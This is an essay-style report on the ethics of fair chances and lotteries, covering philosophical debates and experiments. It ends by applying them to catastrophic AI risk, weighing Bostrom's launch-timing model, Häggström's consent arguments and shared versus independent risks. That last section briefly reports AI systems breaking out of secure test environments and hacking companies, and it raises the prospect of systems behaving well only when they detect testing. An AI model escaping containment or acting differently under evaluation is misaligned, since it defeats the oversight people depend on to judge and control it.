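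Steuwer then changes the plan so that all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs until they reach the target. He finds this plan no less objectionable. But a pilot who wanted to get home would surely prefer it, because it would double his chance of survival. One could also object that if the base assigned the planes by lot, each pilot had a real 50% chance when the lots were drawn. Steuwer replies with a test proposed by Frick, which requires each act to be justifiable to everyone it affects. An officer who orders the planes to take off is sending some of the pilots to certain death, whatever their chances were an hour earlier. That may explain why officers would hate to give the order, but it would be odd for the pilots to be grateful if the officers didn't give it.

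### Otsuka's wheel

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, gives objective chance much less weight. In a case that Spiekermann describes, officials can save a large number of people in the American Midwest in two ways. They can spin a giant roulette wheel that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, each of whom has the same objective chance of being killed. Or they can adopt a policy that will paralyse one Californian, whose genes already determine that they will be the victim, though nobody can identify them. Otsuka thinks spinning the wheel is harder to justify than adopting the policy. He agrees that the wheel distributes chances more fairly, but says this "should not count for that much".

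Like the ex post contractualists who discount complaints, Otsuka weights a harm by the chance that somebody will suffer it. If the officials spin the wheel, somebody is certain to die, so the death counts in full, and death is worse than paralysis. He holds this view even if nobody could ever know whom the wheel would have killed. If the officials never spin it, there may be no fact about who the victim would have been.

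Steuwer objects to this last step. In a version of the case he discusses, the alternative to the wheel is that a named man in Florida loses a leg. If the officials chose this, the man could ask for whose sake he lost it, and there would never be an answer. Steuwer adds that no Californian would be allowed to take the man's leg to escape a one-in-40-million risk of death, so it would be strange for a Californian to complain that the officials hadn't taken it for them.

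This reply is more persuasive for the man in Florida than for the Californian whose genes mean the policy will paralyse them. As far as any Californian can tell, the wheel gives them a one-in-40-million chance of dying and the other policy gives them the same chance of paralysis. Everyone who thinks death is worse than paralysis has reason to vote for the policy, including the person it will paralyse. Steuwer's view seems to imply that we should choose the wheel, because one person is already certain to be paralysed and nobody is yet certain to die. It would be hard to defend killing somebody on the ground that any of the others might have died instead.

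Spiekermann makes a weaker claim. He says that officials could truthfully tell the person who loses the spin, at least before the death, that the result could easily have been different. This gives them a further reason to spin the wheel, which might be decisive, though he doesn't claim that it is.

### If everything is settled in advance

According to determinism, the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, how the coin would land was fixed before the doctor picked it up. Bob then seems no better off with a coin than with the pancreas rule, since he was bound to lose either way.

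Otsuka (2017), in *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, accepts that the real chance of heads on any toss is almost certainly either zero or one. He still thinks a lottery makes things fairer, because it gives people with equal claims something that it is rational for them to value equally. Paradoxically, this means that people's ignorance of who will live can make an allocation fairer. But he doesn't think a hospital could make things fairer by shredding the evidence of who will win. Destroying evidence isn't a way of assessing it, and people should value their prospects according to the best evidence available.

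Otsuka continued to defend this view after Spiekermann's article appeared. Otsuka (2023), in *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries*, describes a lottery as a process that materially affects what people receive, even though their chances are only epistemic. Otsuka (2024), in *Equal chances versus equal outcomes*, argues that a lottery chance matters mainly because of the good it can be expected to deliver, and needn't itself contribute to anyone's wellbeing.

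Spiekermann replies that there can be objective chances in a deterministic world. He draws on work by the philosophers Christian List and Marcus Pivato, who argue that whether something is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe it. The result of a toss may be fixed if we describe every particle involved, but it isn't if we describe only a doctor, a coin and a floor. A coin caught in the hand is slightly predictable, but no human being could ever measure enough to predict one that spins fast and bounces before it settles. By contrast, a genetic test could in principle find the doomed children.

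Steuwer thinks the human level should be the one that matters. Morality is supposed to guide people's choices, so we should describe risks in terms of the options people actually have. A coin might land heads if somebody flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is between 0.18349 and 0.18352. But nobody can choose to flip a coin that precisely. The doctor can only choose to flip it, and that choice doesn't settle how it will land.

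Stefánsson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that a merely epistemic chance could be good for anyone. If new evidence shows that a patient, Daphne, is more likely to survive than her doctors thought, she will welcome the news, but it improves only her mood. This is one reason he takes chances from the best overall theory of the world, the one that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. Such a theory would probably include a rule that a tossed object with *n* similar faces has a 1/*n* chance of landing on each. Under that rule, a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics determines the result of every toss.

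These replies show that we can reasonably speak of chances in a deterministic world, but a loser may wonder why chances at the human level should matter to him. If the state of the particles already determined that Bob would die, it is little comfort that no doctor could have measured them. Spiekermann answers that people who deny objective chance will struggle to explain why we should hold lotteries at all, or why using a coin with an unknown bias seems unacceptable. Otsuka can answer the first point because he thinks equal epistemic probabilities already make an allocation fairer.

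Spiekermann may not need objective chance for his main claim. He points out that we say things like "the Yankees could easily have won", and such remarks can be true in a deterministic world. Even if Bob was bound to lose, it may be true that he would have won if the coin had spun slightly faster.

### What a loser can do with the answer

"You could easily have won" can be true even when the choice was unfair. Suppose a doctor wavers between the two patients and gives Ann the kidney because she has a nicer smile. Bob could easily have won, but he still has a strong complaint. The statement can also be true of someone whose odds were very poor, such as a person who held one of 10,000 lottery tickets, because Spiekermann uses "easily" to mean that little else would have had to be different. This is why he also requires fair probabilities.

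The sentence would console some losers, who would be glad to know that they were really in the running, while others would find the loss harder to bear because they came so close. But even a doctor who only wants to comfort Bob shouldn't tell him something false, so she has a reason to use a lottery that makes the comforting words true.

The sentence is a better justification for the children harmed by the random vaccine than for Bob. It explains why the doctor used a coin and not Bob's date of conception, but Bob is going without a kidney because there was only one. The random vaccine gave each of its victims a 99.9% chance of growing up with two healthy legs, which was a good prospect even given everything anybody could have known beforehand. The doomed children never had that prospect, because the risky vaccine could benefit only other children. The other vaccine would have protected them.

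A loser fixed in advance does differ from one picked later by chance, but if nobody could have discovered who it was in time, the doctor had no more reason to act on that fact than on the unknown result of a coin toss. The difference matters much more when somebody could have found out. If a cheap blood test would have identified the 1,000 children in an afternoon, their parents can complain that nobody ran it, whichever theory of chance is right.

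## How people judge fair chances

Saunders believes that almost everyone would rather have a chance than none, and Diamond appealed to what people feel about fairness. Spiekermann expects losers to accept a result more easily if they could have won. These are partly claims about what people think, and economists and psychologists have run experiments that bear on them. In most, the subjects decide what other people should get, but in a few the subjects have just lost a coin toss themselves.

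### Dividing lottery tickets

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (*When Fair Isn't Fair*, 2020) asked 702 people at a Californian university to divide lottery tickets between pairs of poor families in Kenya. Each draw had 20 tickets and a prize of $10, which a charity paid to a real family. A computer had already handed out ten of the tickets, usually unevenly, and the subject divided the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, the subject could even out the chances by giving two to A and eight to B. Subjects evened out the chances in about two thirds of the choices they made before the draw.

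The experimenters then drew the winning ticket. If it was one of the subject's own ten, they told her so without saying which one, and unexpectedly let her divide her tickets again. The computer's tickets had all lost, so if she had given two to A and eight to B, B was now four times as likely to win as A. Many subjects switched to giving A and B five tickets each. In the four main groups, 44.3% of the pairs of first and final choices began with equal chances in the whole draw and ended with an even split of the subject's own tickets. In another 17.2%, the subject equalized the chances in the whole draw at the start and then kept the same division. These are percentages of choice pairs, not of people, since most subjects made several.

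Andreoni and colleagues call this a switch from ex ante to ex post fairness. But the second choice only makes the families' chances equal again, given what the subject has learned. Their outcomes are still unequal, because one family gets $10 and the other gets nothing. In a further version, subjects divided the prize money itself, so an even split would make the outcomes equal, and the pattern was similar.

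The second choice partly undoes the first. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A and the subject gives all of hers to B, so that each has a 50% chance. If she then splits her tickets evenly whenever one of hers wins, A's overall chance rises to ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%.

In a story by the economist Mark Machina, which Andreoni and colleagues repeat, a mother flips a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Abby wins. Ben points out that if his mother prefers flipping a coin to choosing a child, she should flip again, and she replies that he has had his chance. Most defenders of lotteries agree with the mother. But when the computer had given one family all its tickets and none of them won, a subject who split her own tickets evenly was doing what Ben wanted. So anyone who defends the doctor's toss by appealing to what people find fair has to explain why the doctor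 should toss only once.

The experiment also suggests that people want more from a fair chance than protection against prejudice. Subjects saw photographs of 16 possible recipients but didn't know which two were A and B, so they couldn't favour a family for its looks. On Walden's reasoning, each family in the photographs was as likely as any other to be A, so giving every ticket to A would have been perfectly fair. Subjects still divided the tickets. In one version, the experimenters offered to enlarge the prize if the subject moved all her tickets to the family she had given fewer, which would have made the overall chances very unequal. Subjects refused 75% of the time when the bonus was ten cents and 47% of the time when it was $5, which left the winning family with $10 instead of $15. Some may only have been reluctant to reverse a choice they had just made.

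### Inconsistency or a rule

Subjects who even out the chances and then undo this may care about each family's chance of winning but reassess it whenever they learn something. Economists would call this time inconsistency, as when someone decides in the morning to save money and spends it in the evening. A subject who knew this about herself would want to give up the opportunity to change her mind.

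Or perhaps subjects follow a simple rule, such as treating equally deserving families equally whenever there is something to divide. Someone who follows this rule isn't aiming at any particular overall chance, so she would split the tickets evenly after the draw without feeling that she had gone back on anything. She would also want to stay free to do so.

Andreoni and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by letting 72 subjects commit themselves. After four rounds in which they could revise, subjects could choose before each draw to give up that right. They gave it up 40.6% of the time, asked to keep it 30.2% of the time, and said they didn't care the rest of the time. This seems to favour time inconsistency, but people were more likely to give up the right if they had made little use of it. Subjects who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid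 having to answer twice. Those who had changed from equal overall chances to an even split at both opportunities gave it up only 17% of the time and asked to keep it more than half the time.

Another 46 subjects had to say before the draw what they wanted done if one of their own tickets won. Someone who cares about overall chances should repeat her first division, since it already settles which family wins with each ticket. These subjects evened out the overall chances in 66% of their first divisions. But they asked for an even split in 57% of their instructions, and only 16% of the instructions would have kept the overall chances equal. They can't have been giving in to the feelings of the moment, because they hadn't yet learned anything about the draw.

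Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a rule, which they call naive because people may apply it without noticing its overall effect. When they asked subjects to explain their revisions, several wrote something like "same as before", and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two choices. The test with instructions was small, and asking people for instructions may suggest that they ought to change something. Still, subjects who saw a fair chance as a share of the good would presumably have kept count of the shares they handed out, so the results fit better with the view that a fair chance is a way of treating people as equals.

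### A coin flip or a cured headache

People may also disagree about how much to give up for a fair chance. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), in *Partial Aggregation*, asked 109 Americans about a story based on one of Kamm's cases. Sally is in the jungle with one dose of antidote. Cobras have bitten Ms Smith, who is to the left, and Ms Jones, who is to the right. Sally also has an aspirin, and Ms Jones's husband has a mild headache that will go away in half an hour. Sally can go left, go right and treat the headache as well, or flip a coin to decide.

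A slight majority, 55.2%, said Sally should flip the coin. For other participants, Kneer and Viehoff replaced the headache with an invented disease that, unless Sally treats it at once, causes a mild headache about once a week for life. Only 21.6% of these participants chose the coin, and 66.7% said Sally should go to the right. Kneer and Viehoff's 2023 paper, *Are there Irrelevant Utilities?*, had already found that people's choices depend on the size of the extra benefit.

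*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, a paper for a 2026 conference, repeats the snakebite case with 309 people and adds two others. In one, 323 people imagined sending an ambulance. Two drivers in separate accidents will each become paraplegic without treatment, and at one accident somebody will also suffer a bruised ankle or lose a finger. In the other, 207 people chose between two places to shoot down a terrorist drone. Five civilians will die in either place, but the building at one has a beautiful garden or is a landmark.

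| Case | Smaller extra benefit | Chose the coin | Larger extra benefit | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakebite, Kneer and Viehoff | Brief headache | 55.2% | Weekly headaches | 21.6% |
| Snakebite, 2026 | Brief headache | 65.4% | Weekly headaches | 36.6% |
| Ambulance, second person injured | Bruised ankle | About half | Lost finger | About a third |
| Drone | Beautiful garden | 54% | Landmark | 18% |

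*What Sally, the ambulance dispatcher or the person aiming at the drone could gain by not flipping a coin, and how many participants chose the coin anyway.*

Nearly everyone sent the ambulance to the driver who would also lose a finger, because that driver had more to lose and so had a stronger claim. The drone case is more surprising. More than 91% of participants said the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims, but most were still willing to choose who died based on a landmark. So these people don't seem to think equal claims always require equal chances.

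Giving people a fair chance in these cases adds less expected harm than it seems to. If Sally flips the coin, she still goes right half the time, so flipping it adds half a headache on average. About a third of the participants in the ambulance case would accept a one-in-two chance of somebody losing a finger to give the drivers equal chances. None of the cases tests whether people would accept extra deaths, which was the hard question for Bradley and Stefánsson's theory.

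The conference paper concludes that fair chances have moral force of their own. But the snakebite case offered only three answers, and none of them was that Sally may go whichever way she likes, which is roughly Henning's view. A participant who thought that a headache shouldn't decide who lives, but who attached no value to chances, would probably still have chosen the coin, because going left would leave the headache untreated for no apparent reason. The coin also spares Sally from choosing which woman dies. To separate these motives, the experimenters would need to offer people a choice between a coin and an unbiased person picking at random.

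### What a survey can settle

Kneer and Viehoff give two reasons why philosophers should care about the results. First, much of the argument over cases like Sally's relies on judgements that philosophers describe as common sense. If few other people shared those judgements, we might suspect that philosophers' theories had shaped them. Second, a public health service may need rules that citizens can accept, so what people find fair can matter to policy even when they are mistaken.

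But most people thinking something is fair doesn't make it fair. Kneer and Viehoff accept this about another part of their research, where they say laypeople's intuitions can neither prove nor disprove a philosopher's argument about what is morally correct. Similarly, a survey in which everybody told the doctor to toss a coin would be good evidence that people want her to, but it wouldn't show whether the toss left Bob any better off, since respondents might have been thinking about her impartiality.

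Survey evidence matters more against an argument that starts from what people feel. If most people had told Sally to go right and cure the headache, Diamond's appeal to a common feeling about fairness would look much weaker. But surveys can also produce judgements that are hard to combine. Many of Andreoni and colleagues' subjects wanted equal chances before the draw and an even split after it, and a philosopher who takes both wishes as evidence has to decide which to give up.

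### People who have just lost

Someone dividing tickets between strangers has nothing to lose, so her choices are weak evidence of how a loser sees the draw. The psychologists Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert came closer to studying the loser's view in *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (2025). In 11 studies with 5,925 people, participants believed they were competing with someone else in a coin flip for a good or bad result. In the first study, students expected to do a learning task in which one of them would get a snack for every right answer and the other would put a hand in ice water for every wrong one. The experimenters varied who called heads or tails and flipped the coin.

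People who lost a coin flip thought it was less fair when their opponent had flipped the coin. According to the article's supplement, *An Illusion of Unfairness About Random Outcomes*, students in the first study rated the flip's fairness 6.4 out of 9 on average if they had flipped the coin and 5.6 if their opponent had. The average was 6.0 when the experimenter flipped it, but the groups were too small to say much about that difference. In a later online study with 1,184 people, the averages were 62.9 out of 100 for their own flips and 53.8 for their opponent's. The gap was very small in a field study with 75 losers, but the combined results of nine studies show it clearly.

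The students in the first study really had no chance of winning, because the coin had two heads or two tails. They were in the same position as Bob when the doctor promises him a sham toss. The second study used an ordinary coin, and losers again thought the toss less fair when their opponent flipped the coin. In the studies of winners, those who had flipped the coin themselves thought the procedure less fair and felt guiltier.

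Young (2025), in *Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair*, reports that even before participants knew the result, they thought it less fair for the other person to flip. Telling them that chance had decided who would flip didn't help. But losers who gave a reasoned answer thought the flip was fairer than those who gave their gut reaction. In a dissertation, Furrer (2022) found that thinking about how things might have gone otherwise reduced the sense of unfairness further. This gives some support to Spiekermann's hope that "you could easily have won" may help reconcile a loser to the result, although Furrer was trying to correct a mistake about who flipped the coin.

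In one online study, Furrer and colleagues also had some participants give consent by signing a statement that it didn't really matter who flipped. These participants then rated the flip about equally fair whoever did it, but they were still less pleased with their result when their opponent had flipped. The researchers suspect that some of them called the flip fair only because they had just signed the statement.

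In one comparison in the supplement, some participants learned that they had lost because their opponent's website identification code had more letters. The codes existed before the study began, so these losers had no objective chance of winning once it started. They rated the procedure's fairness at 4.8 on average, while other losers rated a coin flip at 5.0 if they had flipped the coin themselves and 4.5 if their opponent had. So losers seem to have found the codes about as fair as a coin, even though the result was already settled. Otsuka would expect this, and it is slightly awkward for Spiekermann. But losing only meant doing a dull task, and the participants may not have thought about when the result became fixed.

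All these losers had taken part in a draw or contest. Furrer and colleagues didn't include a group in which the experimenter simply gave one person the bad task, so we can't tell whether having had a chance made losing any easier to accept. The results do suggest that a fair toss may be poor proof of equal treatment if the wrong person does it, so a doctor who wants to reassure Bob should have someone other than Ann flip the coin.

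### Losing a real lottery

Real lotteries have higher stakes, but researchers have often measured something other than whether losers thought they were fair. Saunders reports considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove in England began to use a lottery for school places. The outcry shows that the policy was unpopular, but not what the losing families thought of their chance. People can object to a lottery before anyone has lost, or because they would have got a place under the old rules.

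The American draft lottery of 1969 affected its losers much more seriously. The day after the draw, McArthur (1970), in *Luck Is Alive and Well in New Haven*, gave Yale undergraduates a questionnaire about how far people control what happens to them. Those old enough to be in the lottery attributed more to outside forces than students who had answered before it took place. But the group included both men with safe numbers and men likely to be called up, so the result may reflect being in a lottery more than losing one.

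In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Erikson and Stoker compared men with low and high draft lottery numbers, using surveys that had followed the high school class of 1965 since before the draw. Men whose low numbers put them at risk of being drafted became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. They were also more likely to leave the party they had supported. But a man could turn against the war because he might have to fight in it and still think that drawing birthdays was a fair way to choose soldiers.

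Most of these effects seem to have faded. *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* cites a survey from 2014 to 2016 of 912 men who had drawn high or low numbers. The survey found no appreciable difference between the two groups in party loyalty, views on foreign policy or political trust. If the losers still held a grievance against the government that ran the draw, we might expect them to trust it less. But more than forty years had passed, and a man can trust the government in general while still resenting what it did to him in 1969.

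## What victims of an AI catastrophe could be told

Suppose an AI company releases a system that it can't control, or that somebody uses to make a new virus, and millions of people die. The company could give the same reply as in the vaccine case, that everyone faced the same risk and stood to gain from better medicine and greater wealth, so it was fair to those who died, even though they were unlucky.

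It would be wrong to attribute this reply to the companies without evidence, and some of their staff give different reasons for going ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That explains what they do, but it isn't a claim that anyone had a fair chance.

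The philosopher Bostrom (2026) comes closer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could raise the life expectancy of everyone now alive even if it had a high probability of killing them all. But he is asking when the gamble would be worth taking, not what anyone could say to the people who lose it.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

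Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas people who want to stop it sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position and that refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might find cures for most of these.

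His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

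Most people don't value every extra year equally. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. Allowing for this lowers the threshold only to about 93%, because on a typical estimate from health economics, a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much.

In his later models, Bostrom calculates how long to wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. If the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by 5% a year, his formula puts the best launch date just under nine years away, when the risk would still be 32%. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk is only 1% today, it is best to launch at once unless research would cut it by more than about 90% a year.

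This last result depends on the simplifying assumption that one person in 40 dies every year, which gives the average of 40 years but would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The actual figure is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day. At that rate, fewer people would die during a short delay, and it is worth waiting if research would cut the 1% risk by about half in a year.

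Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only the interests of people who already exist and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence will arrive, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret projects or less careful countries. If he has to give practical advice, he suggests moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then being prepared to slow down, because researchers can learn most from testing the actual system.

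If his figures are right, someone who cares only about living longer should want the launch, much as a parent should want Frick's risky vaccine for an only child. But the figures are for a technology that doesn't exist yet, and he assumes everyone alive would get the treatments.

### The taxi driver at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a system called GPT-5.

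Häggström mentions three differences between Altman and the driver, and thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers for permission. The higher stakes are a less clear reason for restraint than the other two, because AI may also do vastly more good than saving five minutes. A person who refuses to jump the bridge can still sensibly agree to heart surgery, because the possible benefit is much larger.

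But the benefits in Bostrom's argument, such as living for 1,400 years, come from superintelligence, and GPT-5 could not provide them. If each release on the way to superintelligence carries some risk, the risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each new system separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

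Häggström also discusses consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but hardly any large project could go ahead if anyone it affected could veto it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to talk of informed consent when people can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't suit decisions on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

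Häggström returned to the subject in *Full speed ahead!*, after Bostrom's paper came out. He objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their own interests. Many people also care about future generations, who don't count in the calculations.

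Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of his limits a kind of deniability clause. This seems harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. But he is right that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who operated on a competent patient without asking would wrong him even if the odds were excellent and the operation succeeded.

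Häggström would accept the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If 70% of people agreed to a launch, the other 2.4 billion would still face the risk without their consent. A vote would be a good answer to a victim who asked what right the company had to decide, but nobody could tell a victim who had voted against the launch that he had chosen to gamble.

### One per cent of eight billion people

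Suppose a launch gives each of eight billion people a 1% risk of death and a 99% chance of a much longer life. If the risks are independent, about 80 million people will die, and the number will almost certainly be within 50,000 of that. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

| | Separate risks | Common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
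| Expected number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Effectively zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Survivors if anyone dies | About 7.92 billion | None |

One per cent is low by some insiders' standards. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

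Bostrom's simple model doesn't distinguish between the two columns. He says in a footnote that we could take the probability of doom to be the expected fraction of the population that dies. On his figures, each person's life expectancy after the launch is 0.99 × 1,400, or 1,386 years, for either kind of risk. By the same arithmetic, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 if a launch were certain to kill 96 people in every 100, chosen at random, and let the other four live for 1,400 years. He doesn't propose anything like this, and almost nobody would accept it, so a gamble can't be justified just by showing that it improves everyone's life expectancy.

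If the risks are separate, the company can at least tell the bereaved that, as far as anybody knew, the launch was a good bet for each person who died, as the vaccine was for each child in the vaccine case. But the company also knew that about 80 million people would die, and it went ahead. The families could ask whether a slower launch would have saved most of those people, and billions of others would meanwhile be enjoying the benefits.

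The survivors could also pay compensation, though probably not much of it would come from Anthropic. According to Nolan, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. That would be $25,000 for each of 80 million victims, and the company would be unlikely to be worth that much after such a disaster.

Some families might have no claim on the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company that took reasonable care would owe the victims nothing, however many there were. Jeb, who lost his arm to debris from an aeroplane, would also get nothing from a careful airline, although Endörfer thinks the passengers should pay for his injury.

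If everyone shares the risk and the launch goes badly, nobody survives to enjoy benefits that the victims missed, so no one can complain that somebody else did better or gained at their expense. As with the dam, contractualists who discount complaints would object much less beforehand to this common risk, even though it could kill 100 times as many people.

People may also care about their families or the future of humanity, so two gambles that give each person the same chance of dying can be very different to them. If four family members each face a separate 1% risk of death, there is almost a 4% chance that at least one of them will die but only a one-in-100-million chance that all of them will. If they share a single 1% risk and either all live or all die, both chances are 1%. Some parents might prefer the shared risk because they could never outlive their children. Others would much prefer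 separate risks because somebody in the family would almost certainly survive.

Many possible disasters fall between these extremes. If there is a 2% chance that an engineered virus will kill half of all people at random, each person again has a 1% risk of death and the expected number of deaths is again 80 million. But if the virus spreads, four billion people will die and four billion will survive.

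An AI catastrophe might also leave most of its victims alive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People who lost their savings could still ask for an explanation and, unlike the dead, could benefit from getting some money back.

### When nobody is left to hear the answer

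After human extinction, nobody would be left to give or receive an explanation. If a risk shared by everyone turns out well, there are no victims to reassure. So the company could never tell a victim that everyone had the same chance, and it has to justify the launch beforehand to people who don't yet know the outcome.

Unlike a bereaved family, people who are still at risk can object, ask for better safeguards or demand that the company wait. So they need an honest estimate of the risk, including how uncertain it is, and some way to influence the decision. Telling them that they all face the same danger gives them no reason to accept it.

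A good outcome wouldn't show that the company had been right. Suppose someone thinks a launch is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% risk of killing everyone. If everyone survives, her confidence that the risk was 1% should rise only from 50% to about 52%. But the survivors might well take this as proof that the critics had exaggerated, and they would probably be less critical of the next launch.

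Some people at the companies have been frank about the danger in advance. Besides giving his own estimate, Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". These warnings give people information they need to object, but warning people about a risk doesn't give the companies permission to impose it.

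In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, including how carefully a company trains a system, how well it can see what is happening inside, and whether it will hold the system back if something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

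If Amodei is right, the reply about equal chances is weaker. The doctor who tossed a coin for the kidney couldn't have given both patients better odds. But if an AI company could have cut everyone's risk from 1% to 0.1%, it could have lowered expected deaths from 80 million to 8 million. A victim could accept that everyone faced the same risk and still ask why it was ten times as high as necessary.

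Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the risk would stay high however careful the company was, the victims couldn't blame it for careless work, but they would have a stronger complaint about its decision to build the system at all.

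### Equal odds and settled outcomes

The philosophers drew their tests for a fair chance mostly from cases about kidneys, lifebuoys and vaccines. This report extends those tests to AI, and the philosophers did not draw the conclusions here.

If everyone dies, everyone faced the same risk of death from the launch. But the gamble as a whole may be unequal. As Bostrom points out, old, ill or poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, and the system's builders may get a larger share of the profits. A disaster that kills only some people may be more dangerous for those without good hospitals. So the claim that everyone took the same gamble is probably false for most launches, even if everyone faces the same chance of extinction.

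It is also unclear how much of the risk is still undetermined when a company launches a system. Training sets the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. If a system would turn on people as soon as it had the opportunity, that may already be true when training ends. The 1% risk would then be an epistemic probability, like the 50% chance that a covered coin has landed heads. Other dangers are settled later because they depend on who uses the system and what they ask it to do.

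Häggström describes a similar situation from 1945. Before the first nuclear test, physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they weren't certain. It later became clear that this could never have happened, so the test had no objective chance of killing everyone this way. The people in charge didn't know that, and anyone who thinks they should have been more cautious must be judging them by what they knew at the time.

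The same standard makes sense for an AI system whose flaws are already settled. If its weights mean that it will kill everybody, it would be false to tell people after the launch that they could easily have survived. But unlike the child with the unlucky gene, whose classmates were always going to be safe, these people are all doomed together, so none of them can object that the company gave someone else a real chance and them only an apparent one. They have a better complaint if the company could have discovered the flaw and didn't try, as with the blood test that nobody ran.

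One of Bostrom's models shows how much testing might matter. In it, developers consider seven levels of risk for their system, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so their initial estimate is 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. After one test, the developers' estimate should fall to about 20% if the system passes and rise to about 80% if it fails.

Real tests may be much less informative. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a clever system might behave well only because it detects that people are testing it. The staff who run the tests are also exposed to the system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Nolan reports that Marks said systems from several developers had recently broken out of secure test environments and hacked into real companies.

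If tests can't reveal a flaw, a company can truthfully say that it couldn't have known. But this is a much better excuse for a doctor whose patient is dying than for a company that could wait for better tests. Bostrom would reply that people are dying in this case too, and that more will die during a delay. He is right, but the company would then have to show that the delay would have led to more deaths than it was likely to prevent.

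### Who took the gamble, and whether they had to

The doctor who tossed a coin for Ann and Bob had nothing to gain from either result, whereas AI companies can make a great deal of money if their gamble succeeds. Their leaders would also die in an extinction, so they are risking their own lives too. But they still need the permission of the other people they put at risk, just as a taxi driver needs his passengers' permission to jump the bridge even though he is in the car with them.

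Amodei says that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slower development would give the public more time to deliberate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but the victims of a launch could still object that the people who judged its risk acceptable also stood to profit most from it.

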